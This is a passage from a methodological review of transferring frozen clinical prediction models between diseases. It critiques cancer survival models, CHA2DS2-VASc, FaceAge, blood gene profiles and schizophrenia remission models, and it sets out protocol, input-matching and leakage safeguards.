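Liu and colleagues call a transfer "positive" if its C-index is above 0.5, and they report at least one positive transfer for each of the 13 targets. This is a very low bar, because a model with no information has an even chance of scoring above 0.5, and at least one of 12 such models would do so 99.98% of the time.

They applied a stricter criterion to the 13 cancers that they had not used for training, which they describe as rare. In eight of the 13, at least one source model had a C-index above 0.6. They conclude that transfer may be a promising way to estimate prognosis in rare tumours.

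How impressive this is depends on how often the best of 13 uninformative models would pass 0.6. If each C-index varies around 0.5 with standard error SE, and the models are independent, the probability is

P = 1 − Φ(0.1/SE)¹³,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of 0.08, each model has a 10.6% chance of passing, and the best of 13 passes about 77% of the time. With a standard error of 0.05, the figures are 2.3% and about 26%. Chance alone would therefore produce about ten successes in 13 cancers in the first case and three or four in the second.

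The standard error of the concordance index depends mainly on the number of deaths. If a score is uninformative, a patient who dies is equally likely to hold any rank among those still at risk. The share of the others whom the model places at lower risk is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. If most patients survive to the end of the study, averaging this share over d deaths gives a standard error of roughly 0.289/√d, which is 0.08 with 13 deaths and 0.05 with 33.

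Some of the "rare" cohorts have very few deaths. The group contains every cancer that missed either cut-off, so it includes prostate and thyroid cancer, which are not rare but had few deaths in TCGA. *Pancancer survival prediction using a deep learning architecture* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 10 deaths from any cause among 500 prostate cancer patients and 16 among 507 thyroid cancer patients, which implies standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.07.

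If most of the 13 cohorts were like these, eight successes would be no more than expected by chance. If most had 33 deaths or more, the probability of eight successes by chance would be below 1%. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the probability of a chance result, because the 13 models share an image network and would often make the same mistakes. Even so, the count of eight is weak evidence. Someone with a rare tumour cohort would learn more from whether a single model, chosen beforehand, passes 0.6.

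Liu and colleagues' best results came from a different method, ROUPKT. It keeps the main part of all 13 models frozen but trains three new components on target patients: a router that picks five models for each slide, a small adapter for each model, and a final layer that produces the prediction. The average C-index rose to 0.681, a relative improvement of 3.1% over the target's own model, and the method still reached 0.671 when that model was excluded from the 13. Because ROUPKT learns from target outcomes, its success is not evidence that frozen transfer works. It does suggest that the models from other cancers contain useful information but do not combine it correctly for the new disease.

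### Slides, genes and both together

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization for Multimodal Cross-Cancer Prognosis*, found that models using both slides and gene activity did better than single-source models within the cancer they were trained on, but worse in other cancers. They used TCGA patients with bladder, breast, head and neck, or stomach cancer, training each model on one of the four and testing it on the other three combined.

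| Input | Model | Average C-index in unseen cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | ABMIL | 0.537 |
| Slides | TransMIL | 0.537 |
| Genes | Simple neural network (MLP) | 0.549 |
| Genes | SNN | 0.518 |
| Slides and genes | MCAT | 0.495 |
| Slides and genes | MOTCat | 0.487 |
| Slides and genes | SurvPath | 0.518 |
| Slides and genes | Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.563 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the combined models do worse because their gene features, learned from scratch, are weaker than their slide features, which come from a large pretrained network. Their results don't fit this explanation well, since the simple gene network transferred better than either slide model. Another possibility is that a model with two kinds of input has more ways to learn combinations that hold in only one cancer.

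Jiang and colleagues proposed a fix that randomly weakens the slide signal during training and blends the statistics of the two kinds of data to imitate an unseen cancer. It reached 0.563, but this was the best result from nine combinations of its two settings, all tried on the target cancers. The other eight scored between 0.532 and 0.553, and only one of them beat the simple gene network. All of these figures are lower than the 0.598 in CROPKT, perhaps partly because Jiang and colleagues did not choose a favourable source for each target.

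A model can recognise the same biological feature in a new cancer without predicting survival there. In *GenoGlyph*, Akbar, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer mutations from slides, leaving out one cancer at a time and testing on it. For TP53 mutations, the AUC (equal to the C statistic) averaged 0.76 across nine held-out cancers and was 0.97 in squamous cell lung cancer. But that cancer is one of the exceptions in which these mutations predict longer survival. A prognostic model that relied on them and was applied without retraining could therefore detect them almost perfectly and still rank patients in reverse order of risk.

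Recognition does not always transfer either. For mutations in another gene, APC, the AUC was 0.89 in colorectal cancer but 0.54 in melanoma and 0.53 in stomach cancer. APC mutations may look different in those two cancers or leave no visible trace. Akbar and colleagues attribute the lower AUCs to the mutation being less common there, but this seems less likely because AUC compares mutated with unmutated tumours and does not depend on how many there are of each.

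### Gene activity in eight unseen cancers

Thedinga and Herwig tested whether a model trained on several cancers is more likely than one trained on a single cancer to work in a new cancer without retraining. They used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained a joint model on the gene activity of 8,024 TCGA patients, along with 25 single-cancer models. They then tested every model on eight TCGA cancers that had not been used to train any of them.

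The joint model's C-index was above 0.5 in seven of the eight cancers, and above the average C-index of the single-cancer models in all eight. Eight coin tosses would give at least seven heads about 3.5% of the time, and eight heads about 0.4% of the time. The comparison with the single-cancer models is therefore fairly good evidence that a model trained on many cancers transfers better than a typical model trained on one. It doesn't show that the joint model beats a well-chosen single-cancer model, because the average includes models trained on cancers that nobody would have picked.

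The evidence that the joint model is useful for any one of the eight cancers is much weaker. The researchers had originally excluded these cancers because too few patients had died, so each C-index is imprecise. A C-index just above 0.5 also has little clinical value.

### Clinical variables alone

Transfers between cancers can use registry records instead of slides or gene data. *Cross-cancer survival prediction using machine learning models* (Cardoso, Egydio and colleagues, 2026) used hospital registry records from the state of São Paulo, with cohorts ranging from 1,594 patients with cancer of the small intestine to 104,532 with breast cancer. The models predicted whether a patient would survive three years from 23 variables, such as age, stage, treatment and hospital. The researchers compared six common cancers with one another and, separately, seven cancers of the digestive system.

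A transfer without retraining counted as promising if the model correctly classified at least 65% of the patients who survived and at least 65% of those who died. About ten of the 72 possible transfers met this standard. Among the common cancers, the successful pairs involved lung, cervical and breast cancer. Among the digestive cancers, models for cancers of the mouth, oesophagus and small intestine all met the standard in stomach cancer.

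This standard is harder to meet than a C-index above 0.5, because the model's cut-off between survival and death must also suit the new disease. Three-year survival ranged from 13% in lung cancer to 84% in prostate cancer. A lung cancer model could rank prostate cancer patients well and still misclassify too many of them. Some of the 62 or so failures may therefore reflect poor calibration rather than poor ranking.

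The successes are also hard to interpret. Stage was the most important variable in six of the seven digestive cancers, so a successful transfer may show little more than that advanced cancer has a worse prognosis in any organ. The inputs include recurrence, which is not known at diagnosis. Cardoso and colleagues also excluded patients with less than three years of follow-up instead of treating them as censored. They conclude that the approach is not ready for clinical use.

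### Training on many cancers at once

If outcomes are known for some patients with the target cancer, researchers can add those patients to a larger training set of many cancers. This is often the realistic alternative to applying a model without retraining.

Pooling data across cancers helps most when the target cohort is small and there are many variables. In *Prognostic pan-cancer and single-cancer models*, McGough, Lyalina and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in 28,079 US patients with 16 cancers, using more than 2,000 clinical and genomic variables. For each cancer, they tested both on the same held-out patients.

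| Cancer | Patients | Single-cancer model | Pan-cancer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small cell lung | 7,157 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Colorectal | 5,059 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Breast | 4,801 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Prostate | 1,235 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Melanoma | 717 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Small cell lung | 446 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Head and neck | 385 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

McGough and colleagues used a method that drops variables unless the data clearly support them. With so few patients, the head and neck model kept only six variables, while the pan-cancer model kept 354. When they limited the models to 9 or 29 well-known predictors, pooling made less difference. The confidence intervals for the small cohorts are wide (0.53 to 0.71 for the pan-cancer model in small cell lung cancer), so the general pattern is more reliable than any single row. In the largest cohorts, the single-cancer models also tended to be slightly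 better calibrated.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of having more patients from the effect of having more types of cancer. When they used all the data, a model trained on pooled cancers outperformed the single-cancer model in 16 of 20 TCGA cancers. When they cut the pooled training set to the size of the single-cancer set, the single-cancer models generally performed better. The benefit of pooling therefore came from the number of patients, and data from a patient with the target cancer helped more than data from a patient with another cancer. In Thedinga and Herwig's study, pooling significantly improved the C-index in 15 of 25 cancers and significantly worsened it in one, acute myeloid leukaemia.

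In the São Paulo registry, where the single-cancer cohorts were already large, training on all six common cancers together did not improve balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among survivors and among those who died) for any of them. For lung cancer it fell from 0.79 to 0.60. The 23 inputs did not include the type of cancer, so the pooled model probably could not account for lung cancer being unusually deadly. Pooling the digestive cancers gave a small but statistically significant gain for mouth cancer, from 0.744 to 0.750. Combining stomach cancer with cancers of the mouth and oesophagus raised balanced accuracy for stomach cancer from 0.799 to 0.802, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

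A third option is to train on many cancers first and then adjust the model to the target. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Foundation Model to Enhance Generalizability and Data Efficiency*, trained a model, MICE, on 30 TCGA cancers and fine-tuned it on three cohorts from outside TCGA, covering head and neck, stomach and colorectal cancer. Its average C-index across ten outcomes was 0.699. After fine-tuning on half the patients, it did about as well as competing models that had used all of them. However, the original training included these three types of cancer, so the result is evidence about transfer to new hospitals, not to new diseases.

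### How pooling cancers inflates the C-index

Studies that pool cancers often report C-indices well above those in the tables here. Much of the difference can come from the way they calculate the measure. If a test set contains several cancers, many of the patient pairs consist of two people with different diseases. A model can order most of these pairs correctly just by knowing that pancreatic cancer is deadlier than thyroid cancer. The pooled C-index is a weighted average,

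C_pooled = w × C_within + (1 − w) × C_between,

where w is the share of comparable pairs in which both patients have the same cancer. Suppose ten cancers contribute equally, so that w is about 0.1, and the deadlier cancer kills first in 75% of the mixed pairs. A model that knows only the type of cancer and guesses within each one then scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725. It would be useless to a doctor whose patients all have the same disease.

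A model's C-index can be much higher when cancers are pooled than within individual cancers. In results from Fan, Jiang and colleagues, a model that used only cancer type, tissue type, age, sex and race had a C-index of 0.757 in the pooled test set, but a median of 0.59 within the 20 cancers that they reported separately. With gene activity added, these figures were 0.780 and 0.64.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only patients with the same cancer. *Deep learning-based survival prediction for multiple cancer types using histopathology images* (2019) did this for ten cancers and reported a combined C-index of 0.611 (95% confidence interval 0.572 to 0.651). The intervals for individual cancers were too wide to support a conclusion. Reporting each cancer separately is clearer but not always possible. *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025)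 reported a cross-validated C-index for only 27 of 32 cancers, because some test subsets for the other five contained no comparable pairs.

Combining cancers with different outlooks under a single disease name can also inflate the C-index. The brain tumour cohort in CROPKT combines glioblastoma with lower-grade glioma, which patients usually survive much longer. This cohort gave the highest C-index of any frozen transfer in the main comparison, 0.71, but a foreign model could have achieved much of that by giving higher scores to glioblastomas, which a pathologist can already identify. The kidney cohort likewise combines three types of cancer with different outlooks, which may partly explain why the model trained on it reached 0.81.

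## What transfers between other diseases have achieved

Outside cancer, researchers have often transferred simpler models, such as a score that a doctor can add up by hand or one based on the activity of a few dozen genes in the blood. We can more easily see what these models measure, and so work out why one still ranks patients in another disease. It may reflect a mechanism common to both diseases, the body's general response to severe illness, or just age and existing conditions. As with the single-model reports in cancer, we cannot estimate from these examples how often such transfers succeed.

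### A stroke score in patients without atrial fibrillation

Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to decide which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, need drugs to prevent clots. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and being aged 65 to 74, and two points each for being 75 or older and for a previous stroke or other clot. The points are fixed, so using the score in people without atrial fibrillation is a frozen transfer.

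Melgaard, Gorst-Rasmussen and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the CHA2DS2-VASc Score in Predicting Ischemic Stroke, Thromboembolism, and Death*, tested this score, which was built for atrial fibrillation, in Danish patients with newly diagnosed heart failure who were not taking anticoagulants. The 33,592 patients without atrial fibrillation could be compared directly with the 9,395 who had it. For stroke within a year, the C statistic was 0.67 without atrial fibrillation (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.68) and 0.64 with it (0.61 to 0.67). The score therefore ranked patients about equally well in both groups, though only modestly.

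| Score | Stroke within a year, no atrial fibrillation | Stroke within a year, atrial fibrillation | Death within a year, no atrial fibrillation | Death within a year, atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 25.6% | 35.1% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 7% | 8.4% | 35.0% | 45.5% |

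The same score corresponds to different risks of stroke in patients with and without atrial fibrillation. Among patients with one point, those with atrial fibrillation had three times the risk.

The score probably transferred because it measures age and vascular illness, which are dangerous with or without atrial fibrillation. It predicted death from any cause nearly as well as stroke (C statistic 0.64 without atrial fibrillation), although it was designed to predict stroke. *CHA2DS2-VASc score as an independent outcome predictor* similarly notes that every component is an important cardiovascular risk factor, and that other researchers have used the score to predict hospital deaths among patients with acute coronary syndrome.

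The way Melgaard and colleagues calculated the C statistic may also have raised it. They compared patients who had a stroke with those who were alive and stroke-free a year later, leaving out anyone who died without a stroke. Among patients without atrial fibrillation, 21.8% died within the year and 3.1% had a stroke. Those who died tended to have high scores, so excluding them leaves a healthier comparison group and makes the score look better at predicting stroke.

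Some components of the score did not transfer. Female sex was not associated with a higher risk of stroke in either group. In *Vascular Disease and Risk Stratification for Ischemic Stroke and All-Cause Death*, a later study of heart failure without atrial fibrillation, Melgaard, Gorst-Rasmussen and colleagues (2016) found that a previous heart attack, which adds a point as vascular disease, was not associated with stroke risk (adjusted hazard ratio 1.00, 0.86 to 1.15). The score still ranked patients by stroke risk, presumably because age and earlier strokes outweighed the uninformative points.

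Results elsewhere were weaker. *Prediction of Thromboembolic Events in Heart Failure Patients in Sinus Rhythm* reports that in a Hong Kong registry, the yearly rate of clots rose from 0.54% in patients with one point to 5.04% in those with six or more. The survival curves separated clearly (p < 0.001), but the AUC was only 0.57. A score can therefore separate groups clearly while ranking patients not much better than chance.

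In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle thickens, a low score can be falsely reassuring. The review *Thromboembolism in Patients with Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* cites a cohort of patients without atrial fibrillation. Those who scored zero had about twice the stroke risk of matched people from the general population who had atrial fibrillation. The disease seems to add a risk that the score does not count. European and Japanese guidelines do not recommend using the score in these patients.

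### Biological age from a photograph

FaceAge is a neural network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025), in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, trained it on 56,304 pictures of presumed healthy people, many of them actors and politicians. They then applied it to cancer patients to see whether those who looked older died sooner. This is a transfer between diseases only in a loose sense, because the training data contained neither patients nor survival outcomes. For the same reason, the model cannot have learned anything about how a particular cancer progresses.

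Among 4,906 patients with various non-metastatic cancers at a Dutch clinic, each additional decade of FaceAge was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.43 (1.35 to 1.51). After adjustment for actual age, sex and tumour group, this fell to 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25). The adjustment removed about 60% of the association on the Cox model's logarithmic scale, so much of the information about survival in the photograph was already available from the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. After adjustment for age and sex, the hazard ratio was still about 1.45 in breast cancer but was no longer statistically significant in lung cancer.

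A second study supports the finding that FaceAge helps predict survival beyond actual age, including in lung cancer. In *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2026) applied FaceAge to 670 patients aged 60 or over who were receiving radiotherapy for early-stage lung cancer. The adjusted analysis covered 626 patients, of whom 283 died. The hazard ratio for death was 1.39 per decade of FaceAge (1.13 to 1.71) after adjusting for actual age, sex, general fitness, smoking, stage and tumour type, while actual age had little additional effect (1.04).

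FaceAge was still poor at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would die. Lee and colleagues got their best results by averaging it with an age estimate from breathing tests, but the AUC was only about 0.6 for survival at one and two years. For comparison, in the same adjusted model, patients whom doctors had rated as less fit had 2.4 times the death rate of fitter patients.

Bontempi and colleagues also tested whether FaceAge could help doctors predict which patients with incurable cancer would live for six months. The doctors' AUC rose from 0.74 with a photograph and the clinical chart to 0.80 when they also saw a risk model that included FaceAge. That model also used clinical data such as fitness and hospital admissions, so the improvement may have come partly from the model weighing those data more consistently than a doctor does.

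The most plausible explanation for the transfer is that FaceAge measures ageing or poor general health, either of which shortens life in many diseases. Other estimates of biological age also predict mortality. The review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* describes 669 older adults whose mortality rose by about 6% for each year that their brains looked older on scans than their actual age, after adjustment for actual age and other risk factors. These adults were not cancer patients, so the link between apparent age and mortality can be explained without a cancer mechanism.

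A face can also change because of the disease or its treatment. *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that patients who appeared to age more slowly during treatment survived longer. Part of the difference in apparent ageing could reflect weight loss or the side effects of treatment rather than ageing.

### Blood profiles in lung fibrosis, sepsis and COVID-19

Blood tests offer a stronger case for shared biology. Researchers had found 52 genes whose activity in blood predicted survival in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *50-gene risk profiles in peripheral blood predict COVID-19 outcomes* (Juan Guardela, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 50 of them also predicted outcomes in patients with COVID-19. In the high-risk profile, seven of the genes are more active than usual and 43 less.

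The researchers set new cut-offs using 11 blood samples from eight COVID-19 patients, so this was not strictly a frozen transfer. They then applied these cut-offs to 100 other patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The percentages they report imply that 59 had the high-risk profile, of whom 23 died, and 41 had the low-risk profile, of whom one died. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.74 (0.68 to 0.82).

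The high-risk patients were also about ten years older on average and had more existing illnesses. The profile still predicted death after adjustment for age, existing illnesses, lymphocyte count and two treatments, but 24 deaths are very few for an analysis with that many variables. A model developed for COVID-19 did better. *Minimalistic transcriptomic signatures permit accurate early prediction of COVID-19 mortality* reports an AUC of 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94) for three genes combined with age and the amount of virus. The patients were different and the model used more kinds of input, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.88 is only a rough guide to how much performance was lost in the transfer.

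Juan Guardela and colleagues think that the two diseases share an immune response. *Cardiopulmonary disease as sequelae of long-term COVID-19* describes some genetic evidence that they are related. In four regions of the genome, the same variant appears to affect both pulmonary fibrosis and COVID-19. But inherited variants do not change during a hospital stay, and two patients moved from the high-risk to the low-risk blood profile within about a week as they improved. The high-risk pattern was also concentrated in monocytes and neutrophils, white blood cells that respond early to infection, and the low-risk pattern in lymphocytes. The blood profile therefore looks more like a general response to severe illness than a process specific to scarred lungs.

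In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *An immune dysfunction score for stratification of patients with acute infection* (Cano-Gamez, Burnham and colleagues, 2022) presents SRSq, a score from 0 to 1 based on the activity of 7 or 19 genes. The researchers developed it using blood samples from healthy people and from intensive care patients with sepsis caused by pneumonia or by bowel contents leaking into the abdomen. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 1.6 in one set of these patients and 2.0 in another. The association remained after adjustment for age, the source of infection and the balance of white blood cells.

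They then applied the score to other infections. In influenza, patients on ventilators had higher scores than those who needed no extra oxygen, but this comparison tests whether the score tracks current severity, not whether it predicts death. In one COVID-19 cohort, a 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 3.1 times the hazard of death after adjustment for age, and nobody with a score below 0.6 died.

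The COVID-19 result involves a smaller change of disease than it appears to, because many of the patients in intensive care also met the criteria for sepsis. The cohort also ranged from people who never needed hospital care to the critically ill, and almost any measure of severity would probably predict death across such a wide range.

Patients with high scores also seemed to die differently in sepsis and COVID-19. Cano-Gamez and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association is explained by an intermediate factor. Blood pressure, clotting and kidney function mediated the link between the score and death in sepsis, while lung function mediated it in COVID-19. The analysis assumes that the immune changes cause the organ failure, but the researchers acknowledge that the reverse is possible. If organ failure alters gene activity in the blood, the score may largely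 measure how ill the patient already is.

Later work fits that reading. *A transcriptomic approach to understand patient susceptibility to pneumonia after abdominal surgery* found that the score measured 48 hours after the operation predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.69, but that scores before surgery did not differ between patients who developed pneumonia and those who did not. The review *Leveraging transcriptomics for precision diagnosis* adds that the underlying gene signature overlaps with that of trauma patients, so it may arise without infection.

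Cano-Gamez and colleagues tested their method in two further sepsis cohorts, with mixed results. In one, higher scores were associated with death, and 42% of patients in the high-risk group survived, compared with 77% in the next group down. In the other, called MARS, patients in the high-risk group had more shock and kidney injury, but they were no more likely to die within 28 days. The researchers suggest that a second, independent pattern of gene activity or unmeasured differences between patients may have hidden the association with death in MARS.

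### Failure within one diagnosis

Models that predict response to treatment can fail even when the diagnosis, the drugs and the outcome measure barely change. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks and collected similar information beforehand. The models used 217 variables to predict which of the 1,513 patients would be in remission at four weeks.

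The researchers tested the models in four ways, each time calculating balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
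| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 reflects overfitting. The further fall to 0.54 came from transferring the frozen models within a single disease. Training on four trials at once did not help, even though it added more patients and more variety.

As with the São Paulo registry models, some of the loss could come from a cut-off that does not suit the new patients, because remission rates ranged from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% in the trial of first episodes. The cut-off is unlikely to explain all of the loss, since the results were similar with other definitions of response, including a continuous one, and with a different type of model.

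Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the data may have lacked important predictors such as social circumstances, or that outcomes may depend on how each trial was run. A model trained on one trial cannot learn the effect of anything that was the same for everyone in it. This limitation matters even more when the model is applied to a different disease. If every patient in the training data has breast cancer, the model cannot learn which of its patterns depend on having breast cancer.

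More recent studies show that models can generalise. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* found that models could do so after training on only 384 patients if they used 33 informative variables. When the researchers added many uninformative variables, the models failed to generalise even with 1,414 patients. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, researchers trained separate models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission was between 0.64 and 0.66, close to the results within each group. Models with only eight or nine variables also performed better than chance.

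Anyone planning to transfer a model to another disease should first test the frozen model on new patients with the source disease. Good cross-validation results are not enough, as the schizophrenia trials show. If the model also fails in a new cohort with the source disease, its failure in the target disease is little evidence of how the two diseases differ.

The schizophrenia models had a harder task than the stroke score, FaceAge or the blood profiles, because they had to predict short-term changes in symptoms during a trial. The other models could use age, existing illnesses or how ill a patient already was, which affect survival in many diseases. If patterns specific to one trial often don't hold in the next, a model that still works after a change of disease has probably relied on predictors that apply to both diseases. Such a model can be useful, but doctors are also more likely to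 have much of the same information already.

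## Fixing the model, the data handling and the outcome before the test

Freezing a model fixes its parameters but leaves many other choices open, and researchers can make any of them after seeing how the target patients fared. Jiang and colleagues, for example, reported the best of nine combinations of settings that they had tried on the target cancers. To rule out this kind of selection, researchers can write every choice into a dated protocol before they look at target outcomes. For a transfer from breast cancer to kidney cancer, the entries might be:

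| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The released model file, identified by its checksum |
| Source and target | Breast cancer to clear cell kidney cancer; any other pair tried will also be reported |
| Input mapping | Genes matched by identifier, with a stated rule for missing ones |
| Normalisation | Means and standard deviations from the breast cancer training data |
| Score direction | A higher score means earlier death |
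| Cut-off | The value used in breast cancer |
| Endpoint | Death from kidney cancer |
| Follow-up horizon | Three years |
| Covariates | Age, stage and grade |
| Success criterion | C-index of at least 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.50 |

Choosing between versions of a model does not bias the test if the choice uses only data from the source disease. Fan and colleagues trained several versions of their breast cancer model on different splits of the data. They ran the version that had performed best on held-out breast cancer patients, so their choice could not favour the kidney result.

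Score direction is easy to overlook because the log-rank test does not depend on it, so a model that ranks patients backwards can still pass. If researchers may flip the score after seeing the outcomes, the reported C-index cannot fall below 0.5, and a useless score whose C-index has a standard error of 0.05 would average 0.54 instead of 0.5. For a model that assigns classes, the protocol should name the group expected to do worst, such as patients whose kidney tumours the model labels Basal-like (an aggressive breast cancer subtype).

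The choice of covariates depends on what the target records contain. TCGA has a tumour grade for 529 of its 537 patients with clear cell kidney cancer but for none of its breast cancer patients, and its treatment records are incomplete.

### What "without fine-tuning" leaves open

Researchers who transfer a model "without fine-tuning" may still use the target cohort in other ways. The table starts with a procedure that can score one new patient without data from other patients and ends with retraining.

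| Procedure | Target data used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Source scaling and source cut-off | One patient's inputs | The model can score a single new patient |
| Rescaling inputs on the target cohort | All patients' inputs | A patient's score depends on who else is in the cohort |
| Splitting at the target median | All patients' scores | Half the patients are always "high risk" |
| Clustering the target patients | The model's output for all patients | A new patient has no group unless researchers fix the cluster centres |
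| Choosing a cut-off, number of clusters or source model by survival | Inputs and outcomes | The result is too favourable unless other patients confirm it |
| Recalibrating the probabilities | Scores and outcomes | The new probabilities need testing on other patients |
| Fine-tuning | Inputs and outcomes | The transfer is no longer frozen |

Rescaling, median splits and clustering need no survival data, so they cannot by themselves make a useless score look prognostic. But they change what the researchers have tested, because the procedure now depends on the cohort's data. Rescaling usually means computing z = (x − mean)/SD for each input, and the choice of standard deviation affects how much each input counts.

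Suppose a score adds the z-values of two genes, each with a standard deviation of 2 in breast cancer. In kidney cancer the standard deviations are 1 for the first gene and 4 for the second. Kidney patient A is 2 units above the kidney average on the first gene and average on the second. Kidney patient B is average on the first gene and 3 units above average on the second. With the breast cancer standard deviations, B scores higher (1.5 above the average kidney patient, against 1 for A). With the kidney standard deviations, A scores higher (2 against 0.75), so the ranking reverses even though the model's parameters have not changed.

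Rescaling is reasonable when two laboratories measure the same gene differently, because using the source means and standard deviations would let that difference affect every score. But rescaling also removes real differences between the diseases, and scoring a single new patient still requires a fixed reference. Researchers can provide one by calculating the means and standard deviations in one group of target patients and keeping them fixed when they test the model in another.

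Splitting patients at the median risk score can make the label "high risk" almost meaningless. *A seven-gene diagnostic and prognostic signature for papillary thyroid carcinoma* divided TCGA's thyroid cancer patients this way. Even if all 16 deaths among the 507 patients had been in the high-risk half, about 94% of that half would have been alive at last contact.

If researchers use survival to choose the number of patient clusters, outcomes influence the grouping even when the model is frozen. Fan and colleagues tried two, three and four clusters of kidney cancer patients and chose three, using a criterion that combined the clusters' distinctness with the log-rank p-value for survival. They compared only three options, which limits how much this choice could inflate the result.

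To make a prediction, Fan and colleagues' model also links each patient to others with similar molecular data and combines information across the links. In the breast cancer tests, they linked each test patient only to training patients. A transfer protocol would have to state whether kidney patients are linked to breast cancer patients, to one another or to nobody, because the scores could differ in each case.

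Choosing the source model by its results in the target disease, as Liu and colleagues did, has a larger effect because there may be many candidates. A protocol can instead specify one source model, or a rule for choosing it, such as picking the cancer whose slides look most like those of the target disease.

### Matching the inputs

A frozen model applies its weights by column position, whatever the columns contain, so each column must hold the same gene, probe or laboratory value, in the same unit, as in the source disease data. If a model was trained on creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and a hospital supplies it in micromoles per litre, every value is about 88 times too high, but the model still returns a score.

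Fan and colleagues took their data from *MLOmics*, a database that Yang, Kotoge and colleagues (2024) built from 8,314 TCGA patients. Its "Top" version has 5,000 genes, 200 microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), 5,000 DNA methylation values and 5,000 gene copy numbers for every cancer. Fan and colleagues list these same counts for both breast and kidney cancer, but their methods section does not explain how they matched the columns. Even with equal counts, the 5,000 genes could differ between the two cancers or be in a different order.

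The "Aligned" version keeps only features that several cancers share. It would not have solved the problem automatically, because Yang and colleagues aligned the cancers separately for each type of task, and breast and kidney cancer belong to different tasks. The aligned data have 11,343 genes for breast cancer and 10,452 for kidney cancer.

To check that the columns match, researchers can match every column by identifier and then look at a gene with a known pattern, such as XIST, which is normally active only in women. They cannot confirm the match by showing that the model separates patients by survival, because so many genes are prognostic in kidney cancer that a model with scrambled inputs might still do so.

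Even correctly matching methylation data by gene may not be enough, because many genes have more than one promoter (a stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading the gene). For those genes, Yang and colleagues kept the methylation value of the promoter that was least methylated in normal tissue. If they chose the promoter separately for each cancer, "methylation of gene X" could refer to one promoter in breast cancer and another in kidney cancer.

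Genes can be missing because of the disease itself. Yang and colleagues removed any gene with zero activity in more than 10% of samples, so a gene that is active in breast tissue but silent in many kidney tumours might be missing from the kidney data. A common fix is to fill in the gene's average from the source data, here breast cancer. If that average is 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a silent gene should have a z-value of −3, but the fix gives it 0. This error shifts every patient's score equally in a simple weighted sum, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking in a neural network.

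When individual patients lack an input, the protocol needs a rule that works for one patient at a time, such as filling in a value from the source data. Some models have no such rule. Fan and colleagues, for example, tested incomplete data by retraining their model from scratch for each combination of data types, and they left missing data in single patients to future work. The alternative is to exclude patients with incomplete data, which changes the cohort. TCGA has 537 patients with clear cell kidney cancer, but Fan and colleagues analysed only 314, probably because their model needs all four types of data.

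### Leakage between source and target

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging prediction model studies, defines data leakage as the inadvertent use of development data in the evaluation. Leakage typically makes performance look better than it is. It can occur even when the disease changes, because one person can have both breast and kidney cancer, and the training data for a model built on many cancers may already include the target disease. Researchers should compare patient identifiers across the cohorts to check for overlap.

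Overlap is more likely in a component that someone else trained, such as the image network in a slide model. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using a network trained outside TCGA. Zhou and colleagues trained their model, MICE, on 30 of the cancers in TCGA, so hardly any TCGA cancer would be new to it. A network trained on the target slides without outcomes cannot have learned which patients died, but it may process those slides better than slides from a new hospital. If its training included survival data, the test is invalid.

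Feature selection can leak information in a similar way. Yang and colleagues chose the "Top" features by testing for differences between cancers, using all samples. If those samples included kidney tumours, kidney data helped determine which genes the breast cancer model received. This probably had little effect on the kidney survival result, since the test did not involve survival.

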